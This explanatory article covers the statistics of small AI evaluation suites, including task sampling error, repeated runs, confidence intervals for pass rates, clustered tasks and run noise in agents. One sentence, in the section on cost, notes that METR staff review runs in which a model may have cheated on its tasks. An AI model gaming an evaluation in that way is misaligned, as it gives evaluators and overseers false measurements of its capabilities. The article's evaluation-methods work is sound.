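# What a few dozen hard tasks can show about an AI model: sampling error, repeated runs, task selection and test ceilings

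## Why the hardest tests are small, and what they are asked to show

A frontier evaluation tests what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and researchers, buyers and regulators use them to follow progress and judge risk. Evaluators tested early language models on thousands of short questions. Newer models answer nearly all such questions correctly, so evaluators have turned to problems that take a human specialist hours or days. Those problems are expensive, so a test may contain only a few dozen. The methods for interpreting a score on so few problems come mostly from statistics and from educational testing, where examiners faced the same difficulties much earlier.

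A *task* is one problem that an evaluator gives to a model and marks as passed or failed. Some tasks are questions with a short answer. In others, the model works as an agent, using software to run commands, read the results and try again, and a program checks what it produces. A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at one task. Models generate text partly at random, so two runs at the same task can end differently. A *task suite* is the whole set of tasks, and the *pass rate* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged so that each task counts equally. A model that makes four runs at each of 30 tasks and succeeds in 66 of the 120 has a pass rate of 55%.

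### How many tasks the suites hold

Sizes differ widely, as five suites show:

- *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use outside software tools: 1,000 tasks.
- GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science questions at graduate level: 198 tasks.
- The suite behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mostly software work with human timings: over a hundred tasks.
- The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest that evaluators reuse for models: 30 problems a year.
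- RE-Bench, one of the sets from which METR, a research group in Berkeley, took its tasks: seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research.

The AIME is small because the contest format fixes its length, and evaluators like each new year's exam because it cannot have been in the models' training data. In the other suites, cost is the main limit on the number of tasks.

### What a hard task costs

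Each task in *MCP-Atlas* took an average of 4.6 hours of expert labour to write, verify and document. At that rate, 1,000 tasks take 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the supply of suitable authors is a tighter limit than the hours. Someone who writes a task at the edge of what models can do has to work near that edge, foresee what will stay difficult for a system that can do everything easier, and supply an answer that others can verify. Their economic model assumes that the cost of a task rises ever faster with its difficulty, and their data on expert labour come from a single company's platform, but it is hard to doubt that harder tasks cost more.

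Some suites also need human timings, so that evaluators can state a task's difficulty in hours of skilled work. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, Lee (2026) estimates in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside the weeks it needs. Timing one person on each of thirty such tasks would take 4,800 hours, not counting the time to write the tasks. That is slightly more than the labour that went into all of MCP-Atlas.

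METR then runs the model six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take a day, but an evaluation lasts at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. Cost can limit the size of a suite even when the tasks already exist. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) combined several existing test sets but used only a subset of each, because every call to the model included a long description of all the available tools and running the full sets would have cost too much.

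Studies with human participants are slower still. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run several to test whether a model helps a person with a scientific task, and it describes these studies as slow, expensive and hard to run at scale. Creating a set of automatically scored questions takes a team of experts one short, intensive period of work, though AISI adds that the scores from such a set can be harder to interpret.

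### Three questions and one pass rate

A reader who learns that a model passed half of 30 tasks may want to know how well it does on those 30, how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind, or whether it is better than a rival. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) call performance on the fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all potential similar tasks *generalized accuracy*.

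A made-up suite of 30 tasks shows how far the answers can diverge. METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, given tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and varied on the rest. The example follows this pattern. Model A always passes ten tasks, always fails ten, and passes each of the remaining ten half of the time, so its true pass rate is 50%. Model B differs only on the ten uncertain tasks, passing each 70% of the time, so its true pass rate is 56.7%. The 30 tasks are drawn at random from a large pool in which the three types are equally common. The table gives the standard error for each question, which is the typical distance between the measured figure and the true one, in percentage points.

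| What the reader wants to know | What would differ in a repetition | One run per task | Six runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's pass rate on these 30 tasks | A's luck on the ten uncertain tasks | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| A's pass rate on the whole stock | A's luck, and which 30 tasks came up | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| B's lead over A on the whole stock | Both models' luck, and which 30 tasks came up | 7.4 | 3.4 |

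Only *run noise*, the variation between runs of the same model on the same task, affects the first answer. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always passes half the tasks and never passes the other half. It scores exactly 50% every time, so its score on that suite has no random error.

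The second answer also carries *task sampling error*, which arises because other tasks of the same kind could have been in the suite. Six runs per task reduce the answer's error only from 9.1 points to 7.8, and unlimited runs would still leave about 7.5. A common shortcut treats the 180 runs as if they came from 180 separate tasks. This gives an error of 3.7 points, which is too large for the first question and too small for the second. Ye cites a study of real data from repeated runs on coding problems, in which the shortcut gave an interval about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

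The third row includes run noise from two models, yet with six runs per task its error is less than half that of the second row. An unlucky draw of difficult tasks lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect. With one run per task, the error is still larger than B's true lead of 6.7 points.

The cancellation depends on the two models finding the same tasks hard. Suppose a model C always passes the ten tasks A fails, always fails the ten A passes, and matches A on the rest. A and C are equally good over the whole stock. But a suite that happened to contain 13 tasks of the sort A passes and seven of the sort C passes would put A ahead by 20 points, and that lead would persist over repeated runs. With six runs per task, the standard error of the gap between A and C is 3 points for a fixed suite and 15 for the stock. Real models seldom differ this starkly,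 but the problem arises in milder forms. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models can differ significantly (by more than chance would readily produce) in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

### Random error and bias

All the errors in the table are random, meaning they raise or lower the result by chance. They shrink as the evaluator collects more of whatever varies, but slowly. Halving the task sampling error takes four times as many tasks, or 120 instead of 30. *Bias*, by contrast, is an error that pushes the result in one direction and stays the same size even when the evaluator adds more data of the same kind.

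MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a 90% score is roughly a quarter of a point. But according to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Doubling the number of questions, written and checked the same way, would reduce the random error but not this bias. Leaked answers bias scores upward, and keeping only tasks that earlier models failed biases the test against particular models. A confidence interval, the range that evaluators often print around a score, usually covers only random error.

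Whether a suite is biased also depends on the question it is used to answer. Evaluators prefer self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so a pass rate that is accurate for the self-contained tasks may still be too high as an estimate for ordinary professional work.

### Whether hand-picked tasks are a sample

The second and third rows of the table are based on the assumption that the 30 tasks were drawn at random from a larger pool. Most real suites have no such pool. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) openly makes this assumption, treating the questions in a test as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. The whole calculation of error for new questions depends on this assumption.

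Critics can point out that the tasks were not drawn at random. Esposito and Zhang observe that designers choose tasks on purpose, for a spread of difficulty, a clear question and an answer that someone can verify. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can justify, sets conditions for generalising from a score to unseen cases. Even the relaxed form of these conditions requires the test data to be a random sample from some underlying population or, for data such as time series, to meet comparable assumptions of stability. On a strict reading, then, the only defensible claims are about the tasks in the suite.

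The reply is that readers generalise anyway, since few people care about seven particular research problems for their own sake. Psychologists had this argument half a century ago, and its classic statement is Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Experimenters at the time tested many people on a short list of words and drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for the chance that other people might have responded differently, but not for the chance that other words might have given different results.

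*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment Clark used to illustrate the fallacy. In it, people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks a few of each at random, tests a group of volunteers and finds that nouns are easier. A second picks different words and finds that verbs are easier. Both results are statistically significant and could hold up with new volunteers on the same words, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general. The comparison of models A and C has the same structure, with runs in place of volunteers and tasks in place of words.

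The fallacy can make false positives far more common. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which no real effect existed. In extreme cases, the usual tests found an effect at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test with the conventional 5% false-positive rate. The simulations also showed that the stricter tests Clark had proposed were very conservative when the words differed little from one another. Brain-imaging researchers later ran into the same problem with pictures and sounds. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that few scientists would trust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, though many accept a comparison of equally few and variable stimuli.

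Yarkoni argues in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that a claim in words and the statistics behind it have to refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. By that standard, a paper that says a model "can do research engineering" needs an error bar that covers research engineering in general, not only seven fixed problems.

Even when test items are drawn at random, the margin of error covers only the variation among those items. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count how often a word appeared in randomly generated lists, with 500 trials per condition. For lists of 15 items, it was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when the list came first, with slightly different wording. The usual 95% margin for 500 trials is about four points either way. That margin accounts for the random choice of lists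 but not for the choice of prompt, which changed the score by about 27 points.

Both sides of the dispute may be right. *Statistical models*, a chapter in an online guide to the analysis of language data, treats the narrow and the broad inference as valid answers to different questions. It warns that the broad inference reaches only the population that the sample represents, which may not be the population the researcher has in mind. A designer who deliberately balances topics and difficulty may produce a steadier suite than a random draw would, but a preference for tidy, checkable tasks introduces a bias that error bars don't show.

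Some suites therefore support the broad claim better than others. "Other problems of this kind" has a fairly definite meaning for the AIME, because the contest produces 30 new problems each year in the same format, and anyone can check a prediction against the next set. RE-Bench has no regular set of new problems, so a general claim about research engineering based on its seven problems depends on how typical they are, which people who know the work have to judge.

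## Putting an interval round a pass rate

Suppose a model attempts each of 30 tasks once and passes 12, a pass rate of 40%. If the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, the true pass rate on all such tasks is probably near 40%. A *confidence interval* gives a range for that true rate. The usual choice is a 95% interval, which comes from a method whose ranges should contain the true rate 95% of the time when the test is repeated with newly drawn tasks. The method's *coverage* is how often its ranges actually contain the true rate. Nearly every common method has coverage close to 95% with thousands of tasks, but some fall well short with a few dozen.

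### The standard interval

The textbook method, also called the Wald interval, takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For x passes in n tasks, with p = x/n, it is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 12 passes in 30, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or 8.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 17.5 points, so the interval runs from 22.5% to 57.5%.

The method relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the true average, even when each result can only be 0 or 1. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The true standard error depends on the unknown true pass rate, so the formula uses the measured rate as an approximation.

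The error bars on published charts are worth checking because they may not show a 95% interval. In a 2026 post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the computer scientist Ian Arawjo writes that AI companies usually plot one standard error either side of the score, often without a label. A bar of that width contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For 12 passes in 30, it would run from 31% to 49%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

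### Where the standard interval fails

Both approximations are poor when there are few tasks, and worst when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1. For example, a model that passes 95% of tasks of some kind will pass all ten tasks in a suite about 60% of the time. When it does, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval is the single value 100%, which excludes the true rate of 95%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated this case for software that sorts texts into categories and found that the standard interval covered the true value in only 40% of samples.

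Scores near 0% or 100% can also give faulty intervals. One pass in 30 tasks gives an interval from −3% to 10%, although a pass rate cannot be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) derives when this happens. With 30 tasks, the interval extends below 0% for one, two or three passes, and above 100% for one, two or three failures. The paper found both impossible limits and zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and from the 15 problems of one 2025 AIME exam.

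Adding tasks does not improve coverage steadily. The number of passes has to be a whole number, so coverage is better for some combinations of suite size and true rate than for others. *Poor performance of Wald CIs for proportions*, an online demonstration, cites an example from a 2001 paper by Brown and colleagues in which the true rate is 20% and the standard interval has better coverage with 30 tasks than with 98.

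For small samples, analysts often replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which is 2.045 for 30 tasks. This widens the interval slightly, but the interval still has zero width when a model passes every task or none, because the estimated standard error is then zero.

### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval*, published in 1927, keeps the bell curve but drops the second approximation. It tests each possible true rate r in turn, using the standard error that r itself would produce, and keeps r if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two limits gives a formula, in which z is 1.96:

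(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)

For 12 passes in 30, the limits are 24.6% and 57.7%. The lower limit can be checked by assuming a true rate of 24.6%. The standard error is then 7.9 points, and 1.96 times that is 15.4 points, which is the gap between 24.6% and the observed 40%. The centre of the interval is 41.1%, slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate. Anglin explains that the formula in effect adds about four imaginary tasks, half of them passes. A shortcut called the Agresti–Coull interval explicitly adds two passes and two failures, then applies the standard formula to the new total, here 14 in 34. This also gives limits of 24.6% and 57.7%.

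The *Clopper–Pearson interval* (1934) uses no bell curve at all. It works from the exact probability of each possible number of passes. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 12 or more passes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would. Software finds these limits from the *Beta distribution*, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers:

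- lower limit: the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
- upper limit: the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

For 12 passes out of 30, the interval is 22.7% to 59.4%. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true pass rate, and usually higher, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

A *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each true rate was before the test. The simplest prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After x passes in n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 12 passes in 30 tasks, the distribution is Beta(13, 19) and the interval runs from 24.5% to 57.8%. Statisticians call this a *credible interval*. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it, which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval.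 A prior can also include existing knowledge, such as the scores of similar models. Bowyer and colleagues advise caution, because an arbitrary prior biases the result, and on 30 tasks it can move the interval noticeably.

| Method | 12 passes in 30 | 0 passes in 30 | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.5% to 57.5% | 0% to 0% | Thousands of tasks, with a rate well away from 0 and 1 |
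| Wilson | 24.6% to 57.7% | 0% to 11.4% | The ordinary choice for one pass rate on a small suite |
| Clopper–Pearson | 22.7% to 59.4% | 0% to 11.6% | Claims where overconfidence is costly, such as a safety limit |
| Beta(1, 1) prior | 24.5% to 57.8% | 0.1% to 11.2% | Cases with useful prior knowledge, or as a building block for more complex models |

In the middle of the range, the methods differ by only a couple of percentage points, and all of them give intervals at least a third of the scale wide. At zero passes, the standard interval is useless and the other three nearly agree. The Bayesian interval cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end, so it excludes a true rate of exactly zero even though the model has never passed a task. An evaluator who cares only about the upper limit can avoid this by cutting 5% from the top alone.

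*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson interval for success rates based on as few as three runs. Three runs still provide little information, even when the interval has good coverage. If all three fail, the Wilson interval extends from 0% to 56%.

### No passes at all

Zero is a common score on the hardest tasks, and it matters most when an evaluator wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. The exact upper limit is simple to derive. If the true pass rate is r, the chance of failing n independent tasks in a row is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

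(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 tasks, the one-sided upper limit is 9.5%. The table above has 11.6% for Clopper–Pearson because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, instead of 5%.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the same calculation. After n straight failures, the upper limit is about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r when r is small. For 30 tasks it gives 10%, slightly above the exact figure.

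The same formula can be solved for the number of tasks needed to rule out a given pass rate. A model with a true pass rate of 10% would fail 28 tasks in a row 5.2% of the time and 29 in a row 4.7% of the time, so ruling out 10% at the 5% level takes 29 straight failures. Ruling out 1% takes 299. If the model passes one task, the number of tasks needed rises by more than half.

| Pass rate to rule out | Tasks needed, with no passes | Tasks needed, with one pass |
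|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

MCP-Atlas required 4.6 hours of expert labour per task, so 299 tasks would take about 1,375 hours. Extra runs of the same 30 tasks can't replace additional tasks, because they don't reduce the task sampling error.

A model with some ability can also easily score zero. One that passes 5% of such tasks will fail all 30 about 21% of the time, and one that passes 2% will fail them all about 55% of the time. A score of zero is therefore compatible with a success rate that would matter a good deal if many people attempted such tasks many times.

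### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Until recently, AI developers mostly published scores without error bars and put the highest in bold. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models was an exception, with simple intervals for many tests. In November 2024 Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed making error bars routine. Developers would calculate the standard error from the central limit theorem, print it in parentheses under each score, and state the number of questions. A reader could then get a 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the score. The main alternative is the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples at random from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies among them. Miller considered it unnecessary except in complicated cases.

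Bowyer and colleagues agreed that scores need error bars but argued in 2025 that this way of calculating them fails on small suites. They tested this with simulated results, for which they knew the true pass rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four suite sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). They built intervals by each method and counted how many contained the true rate.

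The standard interval and the bootstrap both covered the true rate less often than their stated level. Even with 100 tasks, the standard 95% interval covered it only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same design gives a coverage of about 50% with three tasks, 77% with ten and 87% with 30. A 95% interval on a suite of 30 would therefore miss the true rate about one time in eight instead of one in twenty. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at every size, and Clopper–Pearson exceeded it. The standard intervals were also wider than a better method would need for the coverage they achieved.

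The test favours the Bayesian interval because the simulation drew its true rates from the same distribution as the Beta(1, 1) prior, uniform from 0 to 1. This guaranteed that the interval's average coverage would be right. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates bunched near the middle or towards one end. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small suites, though the problem shrank quickly as tasks were added. The Wilson interval doesn't use a prior, so its good result didn't depend on this match.

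An interval can also have good coverage on average over all true rates but poor coverage at some of them. In Anglin's simulations, which held the true rate fixed, the Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. Its coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the target. The Agresti–Coull interval's coverage never fell below 92.5%, and Anglin prefers it for that reason and for its simplicity.

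Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single pass rate. They accept that the central limit theorem works well when its assumptions hold, but point out that nobody can say in advance how many tasks are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large suites. Miller specified "a large number of questions" in the original proposal, and advised that new tests should have at least 1,000 to detect small differences between models. At that scale, the choice of interval makes little difference. For 2,000 passes in 5,000 tasks, the standard and Wilson limits differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

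So the two papers disagree less about theory than about which tests people are using, and the criticism applies to suites of a few dozen tasks. Arawjo's later *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports that criticism. It compared many methods on suites of 15 to 100 items, using both artificial data and small samples from real test results. It recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items. If a model fails all 30 tasks, every new sample drawn from its results is also 30 failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the standard interval does. Anglin fixes this by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure before drawing the samples. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 items.

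### Tasks that come in families

All the methods so far assume that results are independent. Designers often break this assumption by making several tasks from one source, such as five bugs in the same program or three questions about the same dataset. A model that understands the program will probably fix several of the bugs, and one that cannot get the program to run will fix none. After the first result, each further task in the same *family*, or cluster, therefore adds less information than a task from another source would.

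Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, a tool from the social sciences. It adds an extra term to the ordinary variance for every pair of tasks in the same family. The term is positive when both results are above average or both below, and negative when they differ. For pass-or-fail results, the calculation comes down to comparing each family's passes with the number expected at the overall pass rate:

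clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over families of (passes − expected passes)²)

Suppose the 30 tasks in the running example come from ten families of three. At an overall pass rate of 40%, we would expect 1.2 passes per family. The 12 passes might be distributed as follows.

| Passes in the family | Number of families | Passes minus 1.2 | Squared, times number of families |
|---|---|---|---|
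| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 6.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 4 | −1.2 | 5.76 |

The last column adds up to 13.6. The square root of that total is 3.69, and dividing by 30 gives a standard error of 12.3 points, compared with 8.9 for independent tasks. About 16 independent tasks would give the same standard error, so the *effective sample size* is about 16. If the model had passed all three tasks in four families and none in the other six, the effective sample size would have been ten, one per family.

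In real tests the correction ranges from slight to very large. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three tests. Clustering raised the error by 10% on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 reading passages. It nearly doubled the error on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages, and tripled it on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, used repeated trials that shared a prompt, a game and a history of play. Intervals that allowed for this were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored it.

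For planning, Anglin uses an older formula from survey research. If each family has B tasks, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where ρ measures how alike the results within a family are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical). A ρ of 0.44 reproduces the example above, since 1 + 0.44 × 2 is 1.88, and 30 divided by 1.88 is about 16. Even a weak resemblance matters when families are large. When Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a ρ of about 0.11, an Agresti–Coull interval that ignored the grouping covered the true value about 65% of the time.

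With only ten families, the clustered standard error is itself unreliable, because so few families give a poor estimate of how much families differ. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it still had poor coverage on small suites. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model in which each family has its own pass rate, and these rates vary around an overall one, performed well. They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative.

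Anglin has since tested a correction that needs little more than a calculator. The evaluator shrinks the effective sample size to allow for the small number of families, then puts it into the Wilson formula. The shrinking factor is (1.96/t)², where t is the t-multiplier, 2.262 for ten families. In the example, this reduces the effective size from 16 to 12, and the interval becomes 18% to 67%, compared with 25% to 58% for the same 12 passes in 30 when the tasks were independent. In Anglin's simulations, the correction brought coverage back to about 95%, but the simulations used only one true rate and one degree of resemblance.

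For a fixed number of tasks, many small families therefore give a more precise result than a few large ones. Anglin calculates the effect for 400 texts, a ρ of 0.1 and a true rate of 90%. The interval is ±4.3 points with ten texts per person and ±9.3 points with 50.

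## Deciding how many times to run each task

An evaluator can make a result more precise by adding tasks or by running the existing tasks more often. Repeated runs are easier to add, since they take only computing time, while a new task takes hours of expert labour. But they reduce only run noise, which in many suites is the smaller part of the error.

### What repeated runs can reduce

A model's true pass rate on a task is the share of runs it would pass if it attempted the task indefinitely. *Between-task variance* is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of these rates across all tasks of the kind being tested. *Within-task variance* is the variance of single-run results, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, around the task's true rate. For a task with true rate p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the model always passes or always fails.

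Averaging k independent runs of a task divides the within-task variance by k. It leaves the between-task variance alone, because every run faces the same task. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks then divides both by n:

variance of the pass rate = (between-task variance + average within-task variance / k) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. For a claim about the exact tasks in the suite, the between-task term drops out.

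Model A in the made-up suite of 30 has a true rate of 1 on a third of the tasks, 0 on a third and 0.5 on the rest. The mean is 0.5, so the between-task variance is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.167. Only the tasks with a rate of 0.5 have any within-task variance, so the average within-task variance is 0.25/3, or 0.083. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

| Runs per task | Error for tasks of this kind | Error for these exact tasks |
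|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 7.5 | 0 |

Running 42 tasks once each would give the same 7.7 points as running 30 tasks eight times each, with 42 runs instead of 240.

The example copies METR's GPT-5 results. METR estimated that the agent would succeed half the time on tasks about two hours and 17 minutes long. That could mean that it reliably completes half of such tasks, or that it has a 50% chance on each one. The tasks split evenly into those it always, never and sometimes passed, so the truth is somewhere in between. Some of the "always" tasks may be less certain than they look, because a model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six of METR's runs 53% of the time.

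Repeated runs help more when more tasks have uncertain outcomes. Miller considers a case where the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the within-task variance twice the between-task variance. Two runs per task then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited runs cut it by two thirds. In the METR-like suite, unlimited runs cut it by only a third, because the within-task variance is half the between-task variance.

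With real results, the evaluator can estimate the two variances from two or more runs per task. If a model passes a task c times in k runs, the estimate of the within-task variance is c(k − c)/(k(k − 1)), so three passes in six give 9/30, or 0.3. The evaluator averages these estimates over the tasks. The variance of the tasks' average scores estimates the between-task variance plus the within-task variance divided by k, so the evaluator subtracts the second term to estimate the between-task variance. The standard error for new tasks can be calculated without separating the two variances, as the standard deviation of the tasks' average scores divided by √n.

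A cruder way to estimate run noise is to compare the total scores of several complete passes through the suite. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a simulation of 100 coin-toss tasks with five runs each, in which the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from task-level results. Comparing totals also cannot reveal task sampling error, because every pass uses the same tasks.

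Published error bars sometimes include only the variation between repeated runs of the same task. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks for agents, for this. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each run at least five times. A forum post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, recalculated the uncertainty by treating those tasks as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks, and found that chance could explain the gap in 24 of 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard.

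### How much real models vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured run noise in coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each solution. They combined three models with two *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) and two randomness settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

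The gap between a combination's lowest and highest of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Run noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a suite of 30 with the same mix of certain and uncertain tasks would have about four times as much. The median combination would then have a standard deviation of about 6 points, slightly more than the 5.3 in the made-up suite.

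One of the two settings was a *temperature* of zero. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so at zero the output should in theory be identical every time. The scores still varied, partly because computers round numbers differently depending on how they divide up the work, and these small differences then grew. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

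Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being tested. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's pass rate fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at zero. Miller had already advised against using temperature to reduce noise, for the further reason that it can increase the variance between tasks. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below one half becomes 0. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one run per task stays the same, and more runs can no longer reduce it.

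The *intraclass correlation*, a common summary of the balance between the two variances, is the between-task variance divided by their sum. It is 0.67 for the made-up suite. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured it on GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with tools such as web search. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each attempt 165 questions 64 times.

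The hardest level of GAIA has only 26 questions, so it shows how much repeated runs can help with a small suite. GPT-5 passed 44.2% of 1,664 runs, or 64 per question, with an intraclass correlation of 0.63. The 95% interval still went from 28% to 60%. By the study's variance figures, the standard error would have been about 9.9 points with one run per question and was about 7.9 with 64. The study also gives a formula that treats all runs as independent, which here would have produced a misleadingly narrow interval of ±2.4 points.

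GPT-4o passed 6.6% of the same questions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.30. This correlation also falls when nearly all tasks are equally hard for a model, so Mustahsan and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o's single-run results are essentially unreliable needs care. GPT-4o's total score varied less from run to run than GPT-5's, because its within-task variance was about 0.04, compared with 0.09 for GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the within-task variance alongside the correlation, which would prevent this confusion.

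### More variation than the binomial predicts

The *binomial distribution* describes the number of passes in a set of independent runs that all have the same chance of success. Runs from different tasks do not share one chance. The *beta-binomial model* allows for this in two steps: it draws each task's pass rate from a Beta distribution, then draws the runs at that rate. For k runs per task, the variance of the total number of passes is larger than the binomial figure by a factor of

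1 + intraclass correlation × (k − 1)

The formula for families of tasks applies here too, with the runs of one task as the family. In the made-up suite, the factor is 4.3 for six runs per task, so 180 runs give about as much information as 42 tasks run once each. Statisticians call the extra variation *overdispersion*.

Results can vary more than a binomial predicts even after an analysis has allowed for some tasks being harder than others. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted results from AIME 2025 and from Toolathlon, a test of agents, with a model that gives each agent one ability and each task one difficulty. Replacing the binomial with a beta-binomial improved the fit markedly on both. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover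 known security flaws, also found that the beta-binomial version fitted far better.

One likely cause is that an agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task, given its overall ability. Another is that runs of the same task may share something besides the task, such as a faulty server. Adding tasks would average out the quirks of individual ones, but not a fault that affects the whole evaluation.

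### Variation that new seeds do not show

A *random seed* fixes a model's random choices, so repeating a task with new seeds shows how much those choices affect the result. It does not show how the result would change with more memory, a longer time limit or a less busy network.

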